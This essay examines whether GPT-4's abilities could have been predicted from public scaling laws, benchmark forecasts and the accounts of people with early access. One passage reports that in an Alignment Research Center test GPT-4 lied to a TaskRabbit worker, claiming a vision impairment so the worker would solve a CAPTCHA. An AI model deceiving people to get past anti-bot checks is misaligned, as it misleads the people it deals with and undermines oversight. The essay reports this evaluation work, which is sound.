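nostalgebraist had spent more hours with these models than most people, and had used GPT-3 too, but the experience made him more skeptical. Amodei saw GPT-3 write Python and concluded that a bigger model would write much more of it, while nostalgebraist saw the old failures spread more thinly.

His post already contained a correction that weakened it. The July draft said that models almost never go suddenly from not understanding something to understanding it, and that arithmetic was the only exception he knew of. By November he had learned of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by hundreds of researchers. In a livestream in May 2021, the organisers had shown two tasks on which performance improved smoothly as models grew and two on which it jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

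### Chinchilla and PaLM

In March 2022 DeepMind published a correction to Kaplan's advice on how to divide extra compute between more parameters and more training text. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended about five times the parameters and only twice the text, according to McAleese's *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast from February 2023. DeepMind concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

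They had trained more than 400 models and fitted one formula to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula has the same form as the one the MIT group published in 2019, with a floor and penalties for too small a model and too little text. Applying it to four well-known models shows what had gone wrong. The last column is each model's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level, where guessing scores 25 percent.

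| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Loss by the formula | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 | 67.6% |
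| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.04 | 0.19 | 1.92 | 69.3% |

GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on far too little text for their size. To test the formula, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters. It took about as much compute to train as Gopher but scored more than seven points higher on MMLU.

DeepMind's researchers attributed their disagreement with Kaplan largely to how each group scheduled the adjustments to a model's parameters during training. These adjustments are big at first and smaller later. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for all its models, whereas DeepMind's matched the schedule to the length of each run. With matched schedules, longer runs on more text improved models much more than Kaplan's formulas implied. Baidu's researchers had found much the same in 2017.

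This was good news for the loss claim, and awkward news for anyone who had treated Kaplan's paper as settled. The curves were still smooth, but the most trusted recipe of 2020 had been wasting compute. A reader in April 2022 could infer that OpenAI might build a much better model than GPT-3 without adding any parameters, simply by training on perhaps ten times as much text. (People at OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly known this for some time.)

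The table also shows the formula's limits as a forecasting tool. The formula gives GPT-3 and Gopher almost the same loss, but Gopher scored 16 points higher on MMLU. The two companies had used different text, and the formula doesn't account for text quality. A reader also can't combine the DeepMind formula with OpenAI's curves. GPT-3's loss on OpenAI's text was about 1.73, almost exactly DeepMind's estimate of the lowest possible loss on its own text. Finnveden ran into this problem when he tried to carry over his GPT-3 extrapolations and didn't know how to translate one kind of loss into the other.

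Google announced PaLM, the largest model in the table, in April 2022. It was trained more or less according to the old recipe, with more than four times Chinchilla's compute. By the formula, its loss is only slightly lower than Chinchilla's, and its MMLU score was only slightly higher. This supports the idea that loss and average ability move together, at least for models trained on similar text. Finnveden added PaLM to his old graph in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, so by the spring of 2022 anyone could check an extrapolation more than a year old against a model with three times GPT-3's parameters.

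### Abilities that appeared suddenly

PaLM was also the larger model that the argument between dxu and nostalgebraist had lacked. In June 2022 a group of mostly Google researchers collected cases in which a model's score stays at chance until some size and then climbs. One was WiC. Given one worked example, PaLM did better than chance on it, but GPT-3, Chinchilla and all smaller models did not.

So WiC, the flattest of nostalgebraist's curves, had not yet started to rise. The GPT-3 team had suspected that a model which reads only from left to right might be the wrong design for the test, but scaling up the same design was enough to raise the score. dxu's second explanation was therefore correct for WiC, though not necessarily for all the others, and PaLM's score on WiC was still unremarkable. But after June 2022 a reader could no longer treat a flat few-shot curve as a sign that scaling had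 stopped working.

On roughly a quarter of the BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM improved on Google's smaller models by much more than the trend among those models suggested.

janus's reply to nostalgebraist explains how this can happen while the model itself improves gradually. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90 percent of the time will finish the task with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. At 99 percent per token the chance is 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it is 90 percent. A tester who records only finished tasks sees nothing, then a moderate success rate, then near-mastery, although the model's accuracy on each token rose only from 90 to 99.9 percent. nostalgebraist said he hadn't thought of this argument before, and suggested that it might explain the arithmetic results if the model does a sum in several internal steps.

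The blogger nostalgebraist had found gradual progress underneath an apparent jump. OpenAI's researchers had reported that a model with 100 million parameters answers "George Washington" to questions about any president, and that models with 3 billion get the order right. nostalgebraist gave several GPT-2 models a list of presidents and looked at the probability of each possible next name, not just the top guess. The smaller models often had the right name among their first ten candidates. He then did the same with four of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's paid interface. By 2021, people outside the labs could look for abilities this way in models of that size, which only lab staff had once been able to do.

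Sudden abilities support the general capability claim, because larger models kept gaining skills that smaller ones lacked, but they make it hard to name those skills in advance. In *gpt-4 prediction: it won't be very useful*, a post from December 2022, nostalgebraist took the BIG-Bench results as a reason not to forecast GPT-4's abilities at all. Some tasks improve smoothly, some stay at zero and then jump, and some stay at a middling score. Rewording a question can change whether a model appears to have an ability. GPT-3 became a good translator before it could do simple arithmetic, although people find translation harder.

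nostalgebraist considered predicting that GPT-4 wouldn't understand Morse code, as no earlier GPT did. People were making such guesses in an August 2022 forum thread, *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*, where one participant had offered a prediction with about 90 percent confidence. nostalgebraist decided against it because he had no reason to think the model size needed to understand Morse code was above GPT-4's rather than below it. His reasoning fits what the published evidence supported, and it counts just as much against confident lists of what GPT-4 would fail to do.

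### Dated forecasts and their results

The best test of what outsiders could have known is what some of them wrote down beforehand.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind for four AI tests. The forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score any system would reach on each test by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the tests, MMLU and MATH, measured knowledge and reasoning in language. MATH is a set of maths-competition problems where the system has to produce the answer itself.

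| Forecast made | By | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Hypermind | Best MATH score by mid-2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| July 2022 | Hypermind | Best MMLU score by mid-2023 | 72.5% | 86.4%, by GPT-4 |
| July 2022 | Steinhardt | Best MMLU score by mid-2023 | A distribution | 86.4%, his 66th percentile |
| July 2022 | Steinhardt | Best MATH score by mid-2023 | A distribution | 69.6%, his 41st percentile |
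| February 2023 | McAleese | GPT-4's MMLU score | 79.4% | 86.4% |

In the first round, the true 2022 scores on both language tests fell far out in the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. The MATH record jumped from 7 to 50 percent with Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM given extra training on mathematical text. Steinhardt admitted that he and the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress. Even paid forecasters, then, did not reach accurate predictions from the public evidence available in 2021.

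A year later Steinhardt entered his own forecasts, with his reasoning written out, and they were good, though the crowd on another platform, Metaculus, did slightly better. The MMLU question matters most here because GPT-4 set the record. Steinhardt had put roughly a one-in-three chance on a score at least that high, eight months before anyone outside OpenAI's circle could use the model. He expected most of the gain to come from general scaling and from Chinchilla's recipe, and it apparently did. In July he had thought Hypermind's forecast of 72.5 percent was too low, since combining the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva would give about 74.

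He had no private results, but at least one other forecaster did. That person, a participant in the Hypermind contest, skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months.

Two successes are a small sample, as Steinhardt says himself. He also predicted the scores more accurately than the reasons for them. The best MATH score rose by 18 points in the second year, and he had expected much of any gain to come from cleverer methods. Afterwards, he attributed about 11 points to scaling, through a bigger model, more text and a better balance between them, and 8 to training the model on its own step-by-step solutions. Less specialised maths text lowered the score by a point.

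Generalists with strong records in predicting politics and economics did poorly on the same questions. In a 2022 tournament, the first-round forecasts of these "superforecasters" implied only a 5 percent chance that the MATH record would pass 55 percent by 2024. It passed that mark in 2023. AI specialists in the tournament did better, as one would expect if the published evidence was good enough but took work to find and read. Minerva's paper, for instance, came out only just before the first forecasts were due.

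McAleese's forecast comes closest to a pure test of the published formulas. He guessed GPT-4's compute, used the scaling laws to turn that into a loss of 1.87, and then converted the loss into an MMLU score of 79.4 percent with a straight line fitted to earlier models. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. In his *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* (2023), he called the forecast fairly accurate because it was within about 8 percent of the actual score. A commenter objected that it looks worse when one counts mistakes. McAleese predicted that GPT-4 would get 20.6 percent of the questions wrong, and it got 13.6 percent wrong, so he predicted about 50 percent more errors than it made.

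McAleese suspected that he had missed improvements in method, but his compute estimate may be enough to explain the error. He had assumed 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the research group Epoch AI later estimated 2.2 × 10²⁵, nearly four times as many. With 20 tokens of text per parameter, DeepMind's formula gives losses of 1.87 and 1.83 for the two figures. When McAleese worked backwards along his line from GPT-4's real score, he got a loss of about 1.85, so in this range a gap of one or two percent in loss could mean a difference of seven points on the exam. His formulas seem to have worked well, but he lacked the actual compute figure, which only OpenAI had.

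It's doubtful that he could have made the same forecast in early 2021, two years before the release, although he thought he could have. The correct split between parameters and text was not public until March 2022, and the record he used for comparison, 75.2 percent by a fine-tuned PaLM, came even later.

Epoch AI's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* supports the general method. Its researchers fitted curves to the scores of smaller models and checked how well the curves predicted the scores of larger ones. Average scores on MMLU and on a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks were fairly predictable from compute. The paper came out in June 2023, three months after GPT-4, so it couldn't have helped anyone forecast that model, but Finnveden had used the same approach with less data in 2020.

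Branwen's forecasts are broader and harder to score. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), he made about a dozen predictions for the next two years, specific enough that a third party evaluated them in October 2024. Most have no probabilities attached. He expected that spending $10 million on a single training run would become ordinary, that AI would learn to produce video next, and that PaLM would remain the largest non-sparse model, because Chinchilla had shown that money was better spent on training with more text. As far as anyone outside the labs can tell, these predictions hold up. He also thought big models trained with the new recipe would gain abilities that nobody had seen, but that outsiders might not find out which, since few people would be able to experiment with the models.

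He wrongly predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out six months later and created what he called a "Sputnik moment" that panicked them into doing so. He has since called this the most important of his wrong predictions, but he didn't feel bad about it because nobody inside or outside OpenAI had seen it coming.

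nostalgebraist made almost the same mistake from the other side. His December 2022 post predicted that for at least a year after release, businesses would use GPT-4 for roughly the same things as GPT-3 and in roughly the same amounts. His reason was that nobody knew how to put these models to work, and he thought OpenAI was poor at turning research into products. He offered a test as well: either OpenAI's forecast of dramatic revenue growth for 2023 and 2024 would come true, or his prediction would. OpenAI had reportedly forecast $1 billion for 2024, and it took in several times that. So a leading believer and a leading skeptic both misjudged how quickly people would take up the models. Neither the loss curves nor the test scores could have told them.

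### What researchers in the field expected

Two surveys from mid-2022 are better evidence of what most experts thought than the forecasts, because forecasters choose to take part.

In May and June 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed people who work on language processing. They got 480 responses, 327 of them from researchers who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. They asked whether scaling up existing techniques, with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in language processing. Seventeen percent agreed, while respondents had guessed, on average, that 47 percent would.

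The statement is extreme, and a researcher could reject it while expecting the next model to be much better than the last, so the result doesn't show that 83 percent of the field expected GPT-4 to disappoint. Researchers' guesses about their colleagues are more informative, because they thought believers in scaling were nearly three times as common as they were. Branwen had complained of the same misperception a few weeks earlier. He thought skeptics felt outnumbered because they had started to see any believers at all.

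That summer, AI Impacts asked 738 machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. They expected it to take years before a system could write a good history essay for a high-school class, or answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. Within months, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could arguably do both. Whether a model has passed such a milestone is partly a matter of judgment, but the researchers' forecasts were far too slow, even though they could already try GPT-3 and the Chinchilla and PaLM results had been published.

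### The day before GPT-4's release

By 13 March 2023, a careful reader with no contacts at any lab could have very firmly justified some beliefs, including that GPT-4 would have a lower loss than GPT-3. Loss had fallen as models grew, from tiny models up to PaLM and at several companies, and Chinchilla had shown how to get a lower loss from the same amount of compute. The reader would have needed a special reason to doubt that GPT-4 would continue the trend, such as evidence that OpenAI had run out of text.

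The reader could have been almost as sure that GPT-4 would beat the existing records on broad exams. Chinchilla, PaLM and Minerva had all set records within about four months of one another, and Steinhardt's reasoning and McAleese's formulas pointed to another. A sensible forecast for MMLU would have centred on about 80 percent, with a good chance of 86. Someone who expected no real improvement over GPT-3's 43.9 percent would have been ignoring much public evidence, including the chatbot OpenAI had put online in November.

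Beliefs about particular skills deserved much less confidence. Readers had good reason to expect some new skills, because every big step since 2020 had brought them, but not to predict which ones. Nobody could tell from the BIG-Bench curves whether GPT-4 would pass a given professional exam or fail a given puzzle. nostalgebraist's refusal to guess was better supported than most of the guesses. His expectation that GPT-4 would still sometimes contradict itself and invent facts was also well supported, and it came true.

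His larger claim, that bigger models would only improve on what GPT-2 could already do, was reasonable in 2021 but hard to defend by the end of 2022. He had based it on flat test scores, the lack of sudden gains, and how little difference he noticed between one model and the next. Scores on WiC had since started to rise, and PaLM had made sudden gains on a quarter of a large collection of tasks. A skeptic could still argue that none of this amounted to understanding, but that argument would not show that the gains would fade.

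The reader also couldn't have known GPT-4's size or compute, which OpenAI didn't disclose even on release. McAleese expected a model with 175 billion parameters that read only text, but GPT-4 could also take images as input. A forecaster with every published scaling curve still had to guess how far along the curve OpenAI had gone, though the company had had the model since the previous August.

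## Who saw GPT-4 before its release and what they learned from it

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks released with it in March 2023, confirms that training ended in August 2022. Until the release, only OpenAI's staff and people they chose could use the model. Some of them already believed in scaling. Others doubted that a program trained to predict text could ever reason, and at least two of them changed their minds in a single sitting. Their accounts are a fairly direct test of what access added to the published evidence, because they have said what they thought beforehand.

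### The early viewers

Several outsiders have described their early access to GPT-4. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, reported for the Financial Times on the experts OpenAI hired to look for dangers. Bill Gates and two Microsoft researchers shared their memories on a 2025 Microsoft Research podcast. Nathan Labenz, an OpenAI customer, gave his account in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution from two weeks after the release.

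| Who | When | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | During and after training | Unfinished versions as well as the final one | OpenAI |
| Red team of more than 50 experts | From August 2022 | Early versions, 10 to 40 hours each, mostly for about $100 an hour | OpenAI; Murgia |
| Bill Gates | August or September 2022 | A demonstration at his house | Microsoft Research |
| A few Microsoft researchers | Around autumn 2022 | A secret project | Microsoft Research |
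| Selected customers, including Labenz | After late August 2022 | Text only, on OpenAI's test page | The Cognitive Revolution |
| Alignment Research Center | Before release | Several early versions, but not the final one | OpenAI |

The red team was the largest outside group, with specialists in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, law and education. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 41 testers in its acknowledgements. Three of them, Steven Basart, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, had helped write MMLU, the exam collection that outsiders were using to forecast GPT-4. But the team's job was to find ways the model could do harm, and its members learned how capable it was mostly as a by-product. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, got it to suggest a new nerve agent. Lauren Kahn, who studies the military uses of AI, told Murgia she hadn't expected such detailed instructions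 when she asked about cyberattacks on military systems.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines and gather money on its own. In one exercise the model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs off websites. It messaged a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. The center found the model ineffective at surviving and spreading by itself. But the center could not give the model extra training for the task, and OpenAI acknowledges that the released version was better at solving problems. People who saw GPT-4 early generally saw a somewhat weaker model than the public got.

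OpenAI also asked people with strong records in forecasting competitions how the timing and publicity of the release would affect the race between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months and keeping publicity low would slow the race.

The least documented group is a handful of outside researchers. Someone who says they took part recalls signing an agreement that barred them from even mentioning the programme, because OpenAI wanted to keep GPT-4's existence secret. They guess the group had five to ten members, but admit they have no proof.

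### Bill Gates and the biology exam

Gates had known OpenAI's work longer than almost any other outsider. He wrote in *The Age of AI has Begun* (March 2023) that he had been meeting its team since 2016. He had seen GPT-2, the Dota programs and a robot arm, and had opposed Microsoft's investment in 2019. According to Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024), he later told Altman that he'd had the privilege of watching the work evolve and had been "very skeptical".

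In an early 2023 Forbes interview with Alex Konrad, excerpted on the quotation-sharing site Glasp, Gates said he had told OpenAI that its models would need explicit symbolic logic and a more explicit way of representing knowledge to reach their full potential. He said on the Microsoft Research podcast that even GPT-3 hadn't led him to expect a language model to learn from a biology book as a person does, well enough to pass a test and also to create new medicines.

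So he challenged OpenAI to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. The model had to answer questions it hadn't been specifically trained for. He chose biology because the exam tests critical thinking as well as recall of facts. He thought the task would take two or three years.

The model OpenAI brought back answered 59 of the exam's 60 multiple-choice questions correctly and wrote answers to six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave the test a 5, the top mark. Someone then asked the model what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought its reply was probably better than most people in the room could have given. He called the model the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface, which he had first seen in 1980.

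His accounts of the dates differ. According to the essay, he set the challenge in mid-2022 and saw the result in September. Business Insider's *'The most stunning demo I've ever seen in my life'* (2023), which reports what he said on his own podcast, puts the demonstration in August 2022, two months after the challenge. On the Microsoft Research podcast in 2025, he remembered a gap of about six months, which would move the challenge back to February or March. The best estimate for the challenge is mid-2022, probably June or July, because the two 2023 accounts agree on it to within weeks and he gave the 2025 account almost three years after the event. The month of the demonstration is less certain, though August and September are both possible for a model that finished training in August.

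OpenAI almost certainly didn't build GPT-4 to meet Gates's challenge, although his statement that the company finished it in just a few months makes it sound that way. OpenAI says it did no specific training for the exams on which it tested GPT-4, and the training run, which ended in August, had probably been going for some time when Gates named his test.

He could have made a better guess from published work. In March 2022 DeepMind had reported that Chinchilla correctly answered two-thirds of the questions in MMLU, a benchmark that includes high-school exams. On OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored a 4 in biology and GPT-4 scored a 5. A reader who knew the MMLU results might still have been surprised by a 5 that year, but would have had little reason to expect it to take three years.

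Gates was enthusiastic about the demonstration, but in the same essay he wrote that none of the recent breakthroughs had brought AI substantially closer to "strong" AI, meaning systems that can do everything a human brain can. He thought such systems might be a decade or a century away.

### Nathan Labenz's two months

Labenz had no stake in OpenAI and had never worked at a lab. He had been running Waymark, a company whose software makes video adverts. In early 2022 Waymark joined an OpenAI programme that cost a couple of thousand dollars a month and included an account manager, since most customers still needed help finding uses for the models. Labenz was soon sending OpenAI more feedback than questions. OpenAI's revenue that year was only $25–30 million, he later told 80,000 Hours, so a thoughtful small customer could get noticed.

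In late August OpenAI told Waymark to expect a preview of its next model. The email used a code name for the model, but Labenz and his colleagues soon guessed that it was GPT-4. Labenz had a list of things the best public model couldn't do, including writing a Waymark video script without examples and counting words, which matters in a 30-second advert. The new model wrote the script from instructions alone. It also got every sentence right when he asked for opening sentences for children's stories, each exactly seven words long. Two days later he told OpenAI's staff that the importance of what they had made "cannot be overstated".

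Labenz knew that language models make up facts, and that these are hard to spot in an unfamiliar subject. So he acted out conversations he had already had with professionals, because he knew roughly what a good answer looked like. For example, a dentist had once stuck a blob of material to the back of one of his teeth, and another had later ground it off. When Labenz described the blob, the model replied that this didn't sound like standard practice and recommended removing it in much the same way. It also mentioned that dentists often harden such material with ultraviolet light, which he then remembered happening. He tested dozens of situations this way, including medical, legal and car-repair ones, and described the model's intelligence as "human-level, but not human-like".

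This was a sensible way for one person to test a model, although he was both the patient and the judge, and he was working from memory. He spent about two months testing it nearly full-time, far more time than the typical red-teamer spent. After just the first round of tests, he felt that "we're not hitting a wall" and that the existing methods would go a good deal further.

Labenz could see from his tests that GPT-4 was much better than its predecessor, but he couldn't tell how well scaling was working because he didn't know how much bigger the model was or what had changed in its training. The same improvement would have meant excellent returns to scaling if OpenAI had used ten times as much compute as it had for the predecessor, but rapidly shrinking returns if it had used a thousand times as much.

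He also had only a short head start on particular abilities. He said that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could write the video script that had first impressed him.

The early version alarmed him because it followed instructions so readily that it would answer a question about how to kill as many people as possible. He came away excited about AI's benefits and convinced that further scaling called for extreme caution.

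### What OpenAI could forecast

OpenAI's staff had both pieces of information. A training run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat with different settings, so they developed training methods that behaved the same way at every size. They could then tune small models and extrapolate. They fitted this formula to the small ones:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss, C is the compute, and a, b and c are constants. Because b is negative, the first part shrinks as compute grows and the loss approaches a floor of c, as in the formulas from MIT and DeepMind.

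Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI used small models to forecast its final loss, without looking at any results from the run. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast was very accurate. The loss was measured on OpenAI's internal code, which GPT-4 had not trained on.

A ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, as estimated by Epoch AI, is about 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 took. At the same cost per operation as GPT-3, which cost an estimated $5 million to train, the largest of these small runs would have cost about $35,000. So a university could have afforded the experiment, but it could not have matched GPT-4's training text and methods, and like McAleese it would have had to guess the value of C.

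OpenAI also forecast an ability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which a model writes short Python functions. Instead of counting the problems a model solves, OpenAI estimated each problem's pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts that work. It then fitted

−mean(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants and the mean is over a group of problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the left side is 3 for a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. That corresponds to a typical pass rate of e⁻³, or 5 percent. If k is one-third, a thousand times the compute divides the 3 by ten, and e^(−0.3) is 74 percent. This puts into practice Amodei's point about watching a probability rise before the test score moves.

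OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its forecasts before training finished, using only information available before training started. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which had 23 problems, and almost as accurate for most of the others. The main error was on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

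These pass-rate forecasts are the best that any scaling believer is known to have made about GPT-4, and unlike the loss forecasts of 2020, they covered something a user would care about. But the method works only on problems that small models sometimes solve. OpenAI had to leave out problems that some of its models never solved, even with many attempts, because the formula can't extrapolate from a pass rate of zero. The method therefore couldn't predict abilities that are absent in small models, which were the kind that skeptics and believers were arguing about.

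OpenAI gave a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example of what remained hard to predict. In this task, a model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was a good one, regardless of the outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on it, from OpenAI's smallest public model up to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

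The exam results were uneven too. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test-takers and GPT-3.5 in the bottom tenth. On the writing part of the GRE, the American graduate-school entrance exam, the two models got the same mark. On the AMC 10, a school maths contest, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150, below GPT-3.5's 36. OpenAI reported no forecasts for these exams, but wrote that it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before future training runs.

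OpenAI's staff learned what GPT-4 could do in much the same way as Labenz. He recalled Brockman saying in the launch video that everyone at OpenAI had a favourite task that the last model couldn't do, and that they tried it on the new one.

### Whether access made the believers

Labenz's belief in AI predates August 2022, so access to GPT-4 did not create it. Around the start of 2022 he dropped his duties as chief executive to work on bringing AI into Waymark's product. He even cancelled board meetings and offered the board an introductory course on AI instead. By the time the GPT-4 preview arrived, he had handed the company to a colleague so that he could work on AI full time. He learned from GPT-4 how far the technology had come, but he had made these decisions based on models that anyone could pay to use.

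Daniel Kokotajlo also formed his view of scaling from published papers, before he had inside access. In 2020 he argued that GPT-3 confirmed OpenAI's predictions. The GPT-4 technical report lists him among the OpenAI staff who tested the model.

The people who did change their minds after seeing GPT-4 had been skeptics. Gates is one, and Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician then at Microsoft, is an even clearer case. He had thought GPT-3 was good at mimicking the web but had no real intelligence. In 2021, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E drew a chair in the shape of an avocado, and he decided that such models could understand concepts. He still thought they couldn't reason, and set out to prove mathematically that transformers that write one token at a time never would.

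After a year, Bubeck presented his work to Bill Gates and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research. He had a question that he believed no language model could answer. Gates said OpenAI had recently shown him a new model and suggested trying it, and the model answered the question on the spot. Bubeck says this changed his life. He later co-wrote a paper about GPT-4 called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, and now works at OpenAI.

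Bubeck told this story on the Microsoft Research podcast without saying what the question was, so nobody else can judge how hard it was. But the story is hard to dismiss, because he was a skeptic who had made an explicit claim, and one private test proved him wrong. He was also well informed, and had followed the public models closely enough to be impressed by DALL-E. Lee, who admits he was somewhat skeptical too, hardly slept for a week while writing a report of about 200 pages on GPT-4's medical abilities, and then had almost nobody to send it to.

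These stories probably exaggerate how persuasive the model was. People who saw GPT-4 and were unimpressed have little reason to discuss it on a podcast, and a sudden change of mind makes a better story than a gradual one. Still, Gates and Bubeck are describing their own mistakes, which they are less likely to have invented.

Early access to GPT-4 may also have influenced investment. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar extension of its partnership with OpenAI in early 2023, when some of its researchers had probably been using GPT-4 for months. Andrews considered and rejected the suspicion that early investors had seen something others hadn't. He is mostly right about Microsoft's first billion-dollar investment in 2019, because GPT-3 did not exist yet. The suspicion is correct for the 2023 deal, though it is unclear how much GPT-4 influenced the decision.

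### Rumours in autumn 2022

There is little evidence that news of GPT-4's abilities spread through the Bay Area or forecasting sites that autumn. The clearest sign is the Hypermind forecaster who already knew GPT-4's MMLU score. OpenAI had recruited competitive forecasters as advisers and MMLU's creators as testers, so the forecaster could have learned the score in several ways. But the forecaster skipped the question, which kept the information out of the public prediction.

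Other evidence suggests that the secret was kept quite well. Shlegeris apparently didn't know about GPT-4 at the time, despite his contacts in the labs. McAleese's February 2023 forecast did not predict that GPT-4 would accept images, a feature that even Labenz never saw.

Gates gave one public hint in his interview with Konrad, published the month before GPT-4 came out. He said OpenAI had convinced him that large language models showed "significant emergent behavior" as they grew. Because he had recently argued for symbolic logic, a careful reader might have wondered what OpenAI had shown him. But he gave no scores or dates, and he was known to be close to Microsoft, which stood to profit from OpenAI's success.

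### The GPT-3 paper and the GPT-4 report

The secrecy continued after the release. In 2020 OpenAI had published GPT-3's size, the number of tokens it was trained on, the sources of its text, and the task-by-task scores that nostalgebraist and Finnveden used.

OpenAI stated in the GPT-4 report that it contains no further details about "architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, or similar", citing competition and the safety implications of large models. About the training text, OpenAI disclosed only that it came from public data, such as text from the internet, and data licensed from other companies.

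Even the two charts that show its successful forecasts have no absolute scale. The horizontal axis gives each model's compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so a reader can see that the curve fits but not how much compute GPT-4 used. Kaplan's formulas had come out before GPT-3, but OpenAI published the formula that forecast GPT-4 only after the model had appeared, and left out the constants a, b and c, which an outsider would have needed to forecast the next model.

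## Were outside skeptics negligent or uninformed?

OpenAI has never disclosed how much computing power GPT-4 used, so nobody can blame outsiders for not knowing. But "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al.) has been public since January 2020, and many people who worked on language or AI still expected little from bigger models. Whether they were negligent depends on when people are to blame for not looking at available evidence, and philosophers disagree about that.

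### Evidence a person should have had

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues in *Should have known* (2017) that people can be at fault for not knowing something even when their evidence gave them no way to know it. On his account, a person should have known a fact if someone else legitimately expected them to be informed, they could meet that expectation only by knowing the fact, and they didn't know it. Such expectations often come from a person's role. For example, patients are entitled to expect a doctor to keep up with drug warnings, and a doctor who missed one can't use the excuse that nobody mentioned it.

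Goldberg also holds that the missing evidence makes the belief itself less justified. Benton (2016), in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, explains that on this principle a belief can be no more justified than it would have been if the person had acquired the missing evidence and reasoned well about it. Suppose a linguist in February 2020 saw an 80 percent chance that a model 100 times the size of GPT-2 would predict text hardly any better, and that reading Kaplan's paper would have lowered this to 10 percent. If she ought to have read it, Goldberg's principle limits her justified confidence to 10 percent, even though she has never seen the paper.

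Benton finds this odd. If the linguist has already lost her justification because of a paper she hasn't read, reading it doesn't make her any less justified, yet reading it is surely what ought to change her mind. Goldberg applies the principle even to someone with good reason to think the missing evidence supports her view, for example because a trusted colleague told her that the paper showed diminishing returns.

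Evidentialists think that only the evidence a person has can make a belief justified or unjustified. For them the linguist's belief is reasonable, and her mistake, if she made one, was not looking for more evidence. The philosopher Richard Feldman treats that kind of mistake as a moral one, according to *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance*, a book chapter that rejects both his account and Goldberg's. One of its objections to Goldberg is that he lets bad social norms affect what people ought to believe. That objection matters here because, by Branwen's account, academic researchers in 2020 had almost no interest in large models. If colleagues' expectations set the standard, researchers in a field that ignores scaling papers are excused for ignoring them too.

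Both sides can agree that a person with a duty to look did something wrong by not looking. They disagree about whether the resulting belief is also unjustified.

A person can also be negligent in not checking evidence that would not have helped. A doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's records is negligent even if the records don't mention the patient's allergy. A skeptic could likewise have neglected the scaling papers and still have been right that those papers left the main question open.

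These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any particular skeptic:

1. Could they have got the evidence at a reasonable cost?
2. Did their role, or what they claimed in public, oblige them to look?
3. Would the evidence have supported the conclusion they missed, once they had weighed it properly?
4. Did they make a forecast that could turn out wrong?

Asking how much effort it would have taken to find the evidence guards against blaming people for missing what nobody could find. Benton notes that someone who flatly asserts a falsehood invites the criticism "you should have known", even if no evidence against it existed. That criticism is a fair response to overconfidence, but it doesn't show that the person searched badly.

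Whether a skeptic's role gave them a duty to follow language models depends partly on their public claims, because anyone who asserts something invites others to rely on it. A reputation alone doesn't create such a duty. Benton gives the example of a professor who always reviews papers within a week, so that people come to expect it, but who breaks no rule the one time she is late. A researcher who worked on image recognition and never wrote about language models had no duty to follow them.

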